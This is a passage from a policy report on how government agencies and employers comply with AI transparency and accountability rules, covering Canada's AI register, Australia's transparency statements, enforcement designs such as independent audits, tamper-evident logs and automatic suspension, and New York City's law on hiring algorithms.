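Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is older than the American inventory, has since 2019 required departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or help make administrative decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire that scores how much a system could affect people, and departments must publish the results. But outsiders could not easily notice when a department skipped the assessment, because it published nothing.

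A better check became possible on November 28, 2025, when the government published its first AI register, announced in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The secretariat, which also administers the directive, assembled the register from existing sources, including published impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests, as the Government of Canada explains in the register's description. It then sent the entries to departments to verify, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

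This method has an advantage over the American one, which relies on self-reports. A system that a department forgot or chose not to report might still appear in the register because a member of parliament had asked about it. But the register would miss any system that nobody had asked about or documented.

The register lists 409 systems, but dividing the number of published assessments by 409 would not give a compliance rate, because the register includes systems that departments no longer use and the directive covers only those involved in administrative decisions. A fair test would check whether each current system that helps make decisions about people has an assessment. Systems that entered the register through a parliamentary answer or an access request would be the most informative, because those that entered through an assessment already have one.

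The Government of Canada calls its register an early version. It says it consulted the public from January to March 2026 and planned to report on the responses in the fall.

### Australia's transparency statements

Australian agencies had to publish a statement about their use of AI by February 28, 2025. Estimates of how many met the deadline depend on which agencies are counted. Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test* reports that 55 agencies met it. The law firm Mallesons' *AI transparency in Government leaderboard* reports that 60 percent of the agencies bound by the rule met it. If both figures are right, the rule bound about 92 agencies.

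Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* reports on a search of 224 agencies six months after the deadline. The researchers easily found statements for 29 (13 percent), and a deeper search turned up 101 (45 percent). But the 224 included defense, intelligence and corporate agencies, for which a statement is only recommended, and some agencies may share one. Since only about 92 agencies were required to have a statement, the 101 could include one from each of them, or many could be voluntary.

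There is stronger evidence that the statements are hard to find, since fewer than a third of the 101 were easy to locate. The researchers' later report, led by the University of Sydney, reached the same conclusion and added that many agencies' statements were uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

Agencies can publish a vague statement and still comply. Lucy Poole of the Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees the policy, told Information Age that agencies had to give only "an overview of their intended AI use" and that the statements would help build public trust. The Digital Transformation Agency also keeps a central list of links, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, which it updated in March 2026. Each agency is responsible for the content of its own statement.

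Two other Australian watchdogs have looked beyond these statements. The information commissioner's office reviewed the websites of 23 agencies in October 2025. All 23 published information under the freedom of information scheme, but IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* names only four, including the tax and veterans' agencies, as publishing information about automated decisions. The Australian National Audit Office examined how the tax office governs its AI. According to Mallesons' *AI governance in government*, the audit's main message was that agencies need a central view of the AI they use and clear responsibility for managing it.

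### Comparing the countries

The best evidence from the four countries is uneven:

| Country | Filing | Accuracy | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Ministries declared high-risk registration finished for 2025 | Internal auditors asked to test the register | 3 of 9 algorithms met all basic requirements in 2022 |
| United Kingdom | 125 records, number of tools covered by the rule unpublished | Departments identify their own tools | No comparable test |
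| Canada | 409 systems in a centrally built register | Departments verified their own entries | No comparable test |
| Australia | About 60% of bound agencies on time | Researchers found many statements uninformative | One audit of how the tax office governs AI |

Filing improved in Britain and the Netherlands once officials had a deadline and legislators were tracking the total, as it did among large US agencies between 2022 and 2024. The United States has better evidence on the accuracy of its inventories because GAO and inspectors general have searched for systems missing from them. There is no American equivalent of the Dutch test of nine algorithms for assessing conduct, but American search logs and training records show more about what individual employees do.

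The rates can't be ranked because the countries count different things. Australia counts agencies, Britain counts only tools that affect the public, and the Dutch and Canadian totals include systems no longer in use. Britain's 125 records are closer in scope to the 445 uses that US agencies declared high-impact than to the full American inventory of 3,611 uses, but the 445 also include tools that never deal with the public.

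Dutch organizations rated 10 percent of their current systems high-risk, and US agencies declared 12 percent of theirs high-impact. The similarity can be misleading because the EU's category depends mainly on the field in which an agency uses the system, while the American one depends on how much weight a decision gives to the AI's output.

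## What the record implies for enforcing AI rules

Dutch and British agencies filled their registers faster once they had a deadline and legislators were counting the entries. Agencies can evidently comply with AI rules, at least on paper, when someone is checking. Auditors and scholars give six main reasons why they often don't: too few skilled staff, vague scope, speed put ahead of safeguards, changing rules, no penalty, and nobody assigned to monitor compliance. Each reason explains some cases but not others.

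### Six causes, tested on the cases

Agencies often blame staff shortages for noncompliance, and they have lost many employees. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, puts departures from the federal government in 2025 at 317,000. The cuts affected whole digital teams, including Homeland Security's AI Corps. American Ag Network's *USDA Workforce Fell by More Than 20,000 Employees in 2025* reports that the Agriculture Department lost about 20,300 of its 110,300 employees, or 18 percent, between mid-January and mid-June. The department missed its deadlines for new AI policies that December.

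But those losses can't explain the department's worst result, the 73 AI uses that lacked an authorization to operate (ATO). All 73 were in the 2024 inventory, so staff had put them into operation before the departures began. A staff shortage also doesn't explain why the Small Business Administration (SBA) failed to convene its AI board, which would have taken one meeting. Lack of skill matters more for testing a model than for filing a document, and it matters most at small agencies. Langevin found that the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, was still working out its procedures for high-impact AI and waivers.

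Agencies' uncertainty about what a rule covers explains missing documents well. In 2022, agencies didn't know whether they had to publish an inventory, and most published nothing. In 2024, OMB told them exactly what to publish, and every large agency did. But San Francisco's ban on police face recognition was clear, and officers still got around it by asking neighboring forces to run the searches. Agencies can also exploit a vague rule, and some may have done so by deciding that an AI tool was not "a principal basis" for a decision. A clearer definition would help agencies that want to comply, but someone outside the agency would have to apply it to those that don't.

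The Agriculture Department's inspector general faulted the department for using AI before controls were in place, and warned that fixing security and privacy afterward is harder and more expensive. ICE officers also used a face-scanning app for months before its safeguards were finished. But the San Francisco police had owned their GPS trackers and robots since before 2019, so haste doesn't explain why they had no use policies for them.

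Changing rules give agencies a reason to wait. The SBA filed the documents OMB required in 2024 but fell behind on those required under the next administration's memo. In San Francisco, a December 2024 amendment moved the job of writing use policies from a city committee to the departments that own the technology. Fifteen months later, the police were still using 26 technologies without a policy. Agencies have also broken rules that stayed the same, such as Agriculture's rule on ATOs, which dates from 2014.

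Agencies also face no penalty for breaking these rules. Lawrence and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who studied whether agencies publish their guidance documents and concluded that a legal duty to disclose isn't enough without incentives or consequences. GAO's experience supports this. More than two years after it made 35 recommendations on AI, agencies had carried out only four. Yet all 24 large agencies published compliance plans in 2024 without any threat of a fine. Agencies seem willing to file without a penalty when the White House is paying attention. Lawrence and colleagues noticed that OMB has extra authority over the finances of nearly all the agencies that published inventories after their study came out.

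Of the possible explanations for noncompliance, the lack of a monitor fits the most cases. San Francisco had assigned no one to monitor compliance, and the city's Controller's Office traced several problems to this, including late disclosure of emergency uses and departments investigating complaints against themselves. At the SBA, nobody was responsible for the inventory. At ICE, nobody checked Clearview accounts after opening them until GAO pointed this out. Austin is the main counterexample, because a unit there audited the use of license plate readers every quarter, and officers still left many searches undocumented. But that unit belonged to the police department and did not publish the failure rate. A monitor seems to need independence and some way to get its findings acted on.

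### Independent checks instead of self-reports

Under this design, an examiner from outside the program would pick systems from the agency's inventory, ask for the test results and signed impact assessments, and record which documents exist, rather than accept a "yes" on a form as proof of testing. The Treasury's inspector general for taxes ran this kind of check on five AI uses at the IRS and found testing documents for only one.

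A random sample would make the method far more useful. If inspectors general drew 60 of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory at random and found complete evidence for 30, the governmentwide share with complete evidence would probably be between 38 and 62 percent. That range is wide, but nobody has a governmentwide figure now. At two weeks per system, the work would take two or three people working for a year.

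Yearly evaluations of agencies' AI use would improve oversight by showing Congress which agencies are failing, but the agencies would still have to fix the failures. Congress already requires yearly evaluations of agencies' information security, and for much of the time it has done so, inspectors general have rated most large agencies' programs ineffective. The Department of Agriculture put its 73 unauthorized AI uses into operation while those evaluations were required.

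It also matters who chooses and pays the examiner. The best evidence is an experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally hired the auditors who measured their emissions. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

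Agriculture could run into the same conflict. The USDA Office of Inspector General reported that the department was exploring a contract with an outside company to test and validate AI products, but had set no date as of March 2026. If the department picks the company and can decline to renew the contract, the company has a reason to be lenient.

### A check at purchase

The Department of Agriculture promised a checklist for its IT purchases. Before the Chief AI Officer or a delegate approves a purchase, the buyer would have to confirm that the AI use is in the inventory and that someone has determined whether it is high-impact. Checking at this point is sensible because nobody depends on the tool yet and the vendor still wants the sale.

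San Francisco already requires a department to certify to the city's contracting office, before starting an IT purchase, that it has checked whether the product counts as surveillance technology and whether an approved policy covers it. The results look fairly good, since all 37 technologies that the city listed in March 2026 as in use without a policy predate the 2019 law. However, the list depends on what departments report, and the police can now try new technology for a year before proposing a policy.

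The main drawback of reviewing checklists is delay. If a department makes 5,000 IT purchases a year and each checklist takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews take 1,250 hours, about two-thirds of one person's working year. That seems manageable even for a department that has lost 18 percent of its staff, unless one busy official has to approve everything.

The bigger problem is AI that never goes through purchasing. About 80 percent of the AI uses in the IRS inventory involve a contract, so a purchasing checklist would miss at least a fifth of them. It would also miss AI that a vendor adds in a later software update, and help from outsiders, such as the nonprofit that sent face recognition alerts to New Orleans police. Buyers may also give wrong answers without knowing it. IRS officials didn't know that their identity-checking contractor used AI, so the vendor would have to answer that question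 on the form. At the Department of Agriculture, the Chief AI Officer can deny a purchase but is also responsible for promoting AI.

### Automatic suspension

OMB already orders agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards, but each agency decides whether its own system complies. Automatic suspension would take that decision away from the agency. Permission to run a system would expire on a fixed date unless the agency had filed the required evidence with an office outside the program.

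San Francisco's ordinance has the opposite default and lets departments keep using older equipment that has no approved policy. Almost seven years after the law passed, only 3 of the police department's 33 listed technologies had approved policies. If the police had lost the right to use the equipment after, say, two years, they would probably have written the policies.

The closest federal test of a stop date was the April 2026 deadline. Veterans Affairs documented its safeguards for 90 uses and retired or pulled back four others, which suggests that a stop date can get agencies to act. But Energy relabeled both of its deployed high-impact uses that month, and ICE later moved its license plate tool back to pilot status. A real threat of suspension would make relabeling more tempting, so a stop date works only if an official outside the program has to approve a lower label.

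Suspension can also hurt the people a system serves. Veterans Affairs' REACH VET program uses a model to find veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Langevin worries that the model includes race and that some of its flags may be wrong. Those are good reasons to test it thoroughly, but switching it off over a missing signature could mean that nobody contacts a veteran in danger. The Dutch bank that stopped using an algorithm for personal budgets found that its staff had more manual work and fewer warnings of misuse. A staged suspension would reduce the harm. The agency could first lose the right to add users or purposes, and have to stop using the system only after staff had time to prepare a manual substitute.

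### Lawsuits, fines and budgets

A right to sue lets people outside government enforce a rule that officials have neglected. San Francisco's ordinance gives the city 30 days to fix a violation before anyone can sue, which should spare it lawsuits over honest mistakes. But that period and the lawsuit Secure Justice then filed have not produced most of the missing police policies. In Oakland, the group has already filed its second suit.

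These suits cost cities money, as some San Francisco supervisors have complained, and they address only breaches that outsiders can see. Outsiders can spot a missing policy on a public list, but they usually can't tell when a federal agency has skipped a bias test. Congress would have to write the federal safeguards into a statute to create a right to sue over them, since OMB's memos bind only the executive branch.

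Another option is to fine the agency, which has a precedent in environmental law. In 1992, the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not collect punitive fines from the Energy Department for past pollution violations at a uranium plant. Congress changed the law within months so that states could fine federal facilities over hazardous waste. But Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), which compared public and private facilities under the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, found that the public ones broke the rules more often and that regulators were less likely to penalize them. A fine also comes out of public money, possibly the money the agency needed to comply.

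Congress or OMB could instead withhold money for new AI until an agency's existing systems meet the rules. San Francisco has a limited form of this. According to the Controller's Office, the ordinance requires a department to have approved policies for its existing technology before it can buy more. The city's police have nonetheless been piloting AI that analyzes video, because voters exempted such trials in 2024. Politicians could likewise weaken or remove a funding condition.

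Money can also serve as a reward. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration may have listed so many AI uses partly to show why it deserved more funding for AI, which it got, though this is only one possible reading of one agency's behavior. One difficulty with withholding money is that the agencies with the weakest safeguards are often the poorest. Langevin argues that agencies need more funding and staff to carry out their compliance plans. Cutting a small agency's budget would make it harder to hire someone to test its models.

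### Logs and reporting channels

A log is better evidence if the people it covers can't secretly edit it. The agency could store each entry with a hash, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous entry's code. If somebody later deletes or changes a search, the codes after it no longer match, and anyone who kept a copy of the old codes can detect the change. The agency could then give outsiders the log with each license plate replaced by a random label. They would see that one officer had looked up the same car 40 times, but not whose car it was.

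Limited evidence suggests that open logs help expose breaches sooner. Reporters with access to the log found the Highway Patrol's search of Oakland's plate data much sooner than other reporters found the New Orleans face recognition alerts, which left almost nothing in police records. These two cases can't show how much of the difference comes from the logs, because the cities, reporters and breaches also differed.

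Police could reasonably object that a suspect might learn from a published log that someone was looking for a particular car. Releasing logs after six months would remove most of that risk but delay the discovery of misuse. Making a log tamper-resistant also doesn't stop officers from entering a false reason for a search. An agency can partly solve this by having the software pull the case number from the dispatch system instead of letting officers type it in.

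Logs may matter more as agencies give tasks to AI agents, software that carries out several steps by itself. Will reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at Agriculture, wants AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us". Rojas would give agents minimal privileges and let them run without a person only where the agency has good risk management. He said Agriculture does, but the department's inspector general had found five months earlier that it didn't. An agent's account of its own work is also a self-report, so staff would need a separate record that the agent can't change.

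Protected reporting channels can expose breaches that leave no log. They cost little, and a leak revealed ICE's app within weeks. Congress could remove some of the doubt about who is protected by listing OMB's AI memos among the rules whose violation federal whistleblowers may report, and by protecting contractors' employees who speak to the press. But legal protection is slow, and few people will risk their jobs when a ruling may come only after they have lost them.

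### Duties graded by risk

Grading systems by risk lets agencies focus their effort on those that could do the most harm. San Francisco's auditors recommended grading for that reason. In the Controller's Office press release, *Audit Finds 2019 City Law on Surveillance Technology Needs to Be Revised*, they criticized the law as written for preventing the city from using its resources efficiently.

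A government can also cut its workload by auditing all its technology less often. San Francisco Public Press' *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* describes a proposal to have the Controller audit surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. It was part of a bill of more than 350 pages meant to reduce reporting requirements across the city government. Lee Hepner, a lawyer who helped write the surveillance ordinance, objected that five years is too long when the technology develops so quickly. The Controller seems to have published only two audits in the first six years, so the proposal would partly bring the law into line with existing practice. But it would treat police drones and the city's public Wi-Fi alike, which the Controller had criticized.

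The main objection to grading is that it gives an agency a reason to choose a low grade. Federal agencies have relabeled high-impact AI, and Dutch organizations have given similar fingerprint systems three different ratings. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) also found that agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently. Veterans Affairs is developing AI that would listen to calls to its crisis line and assess the caller's risk of suicide, and Energy is testing AI to control nuclear reactors. Only one of the striking projects they describe, at the Justice Department, even proposed to involve the public. Agencies didn't have to involve the public in the others because they had not labeled them high-impact.

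Sanders and Schneier admire a 2016 French law that attaches duties to the type of decision. If an algorithm automates an administrative decision, the people affected must be told and can appeal to a human, and anyone can request records about the algorithm. An official can't escape these duties by judging that the risk is low, but could still claim that a person, not the algorithm, made the decision. Sanders and Schneier offer no evidence on how well French agencies comply. Having someone outside the program assign the risk grade, as San Jose's privacy office does, seems a better safeguard than rewording the definition.

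### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 applied several of these designs to private employers. The law covers software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to check it for bias by race and sex, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

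The audits report impact ratios. If a tool passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women to the next round, the ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. By convention, a ratio under 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio under 0.8 and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and their teachers found:

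| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without current openings there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures are not compliance rates, because employers largely decide whether the law covers them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including human judgment. Two companies could use the same software to rank applicants, and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, which complies with the law but leaves nothing on a website. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot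 tell a breach from an exemption. The federal "principal basis" test creates the same uncertainty about agencies.

The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to hide a bad result, since a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination suit. The fine for not posting an audit can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If an employer has a one in 200 chance of paying that yearly maximum, the expected cost is about $2,700.

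Independent auditors did not solve the problem, partly because the employer hires them and controls publication. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules don't settle whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Two honest auditors could examine the same software and reach different results, so a requirement for independent verification also needs a testing standard.

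DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 audit in which the state comptroller called the city's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The city department had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

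The department also relied on complaints. The state auditors tested the city's 311 hotline by calling about hiring tools, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. Applicants rejected by an undisclosed tool would have had no reason to call. The law gives job seekers no right to sue, so they had no other way to enforce it when the hotline failed.

The department has since accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures and demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, under a commissioner who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, though *Null Compliance* argues that the hiring law itself gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint.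 *Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it, and that employers file their audits in one public place.

### Regulating companies after failing to list one's own AI

Lawrence and colleagues see the rules on government AI as a test of state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its own policies. To regulate companies, officials have to find the systems a law covers, decide which are risky and judge whether the safety tests are any good. Agencies have had trouble doing all three for their own systems, even though they own the records and can order staff to answer questions. Companies will probably be harder to regulate, because they can refuse to cooperate, hire lawyers and move systems elsewhere.

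New York City seems to support this. It lacked a full list of its own AI while it was missing violations in companies' published audits. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a follow-up by the state comptroller, who found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations. City agencies still report their own tools, and some risk assessments are voluntary. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June. By September, the city had budgeted six positions for it but announced little else. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools.

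The best reply is that regulating others is a different job from regulating oneself. An agency that polices itself has to embarrass its own managers and slow down its own projects, while a separate regulator does neither. Konisky and Teodoro's findings suggest that private firms may obey a regulator better than public bodies do. Research that Lawrence and colleagues cite suggests that agencies neglect duties far from their main work. An AI inventory is a distraction for a department that runs farm programs, but inspecting products is a product safety regulator's main job. In 2022, the Department of Health and Human Services wrote one of the most detailed plans for regulating AI. The department includes the Food and Drug Administration, which already had a plan for AI in medical devices.

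New York City's consumer department was a separate regulator doing its ordinary work, and it still missed most of the problems. The failure was partly the City Council's, because the hiring law gave the department poor tools. A better-designed law might have worked with the same staff.

Compliance has improved, but mostly in filing documents. Researchers found AI plans from only five federal agencies in 2022, while all 24 of the largest agencies published compliance plans in 2024. New York has also put more money into enforcement. Regulators of companies would mainly need skills that agencies have shown less often, such as checking whether a list is complete and whether a test was sound.

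Some of the unmet duties were also minor paperwork. San Francisco's auditors considered several skipped steps harmless. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every requirement the same weight, but they also found important items missing. By November 2022, OMB had not issued the guidance on agencies' use of AI that Congress wanted by October 2021. The Office of Personnel Management had not estimated how many AI specialists each agency needed, and without that estimate the government will have trouble staffing a regulator.

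Public opinion adds a political difficulty. Langevin cites an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. Langevin argues that agencies could earn more trust by visibly governing their own AI well, though the survey doesn't show whether people know or care how well agencies follow their internal rules.

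The record gives lawmakers reason to worry about self-policing as well as low enforcement capacity. New York's hiring law let companies decide whether it covered them, choose their own auditors and post their own results, and federal agencies classify and report on their own AI in much the same way. Lawmakers who write rules for AI companies can avoid these choices even if they can't quickly hire more experts. New York will soon provide some evidence on how much the experts matter. If the department's new staff review the same 32 companies and find most of what the state auditors found, a lack of money was probably a large part of the problem.
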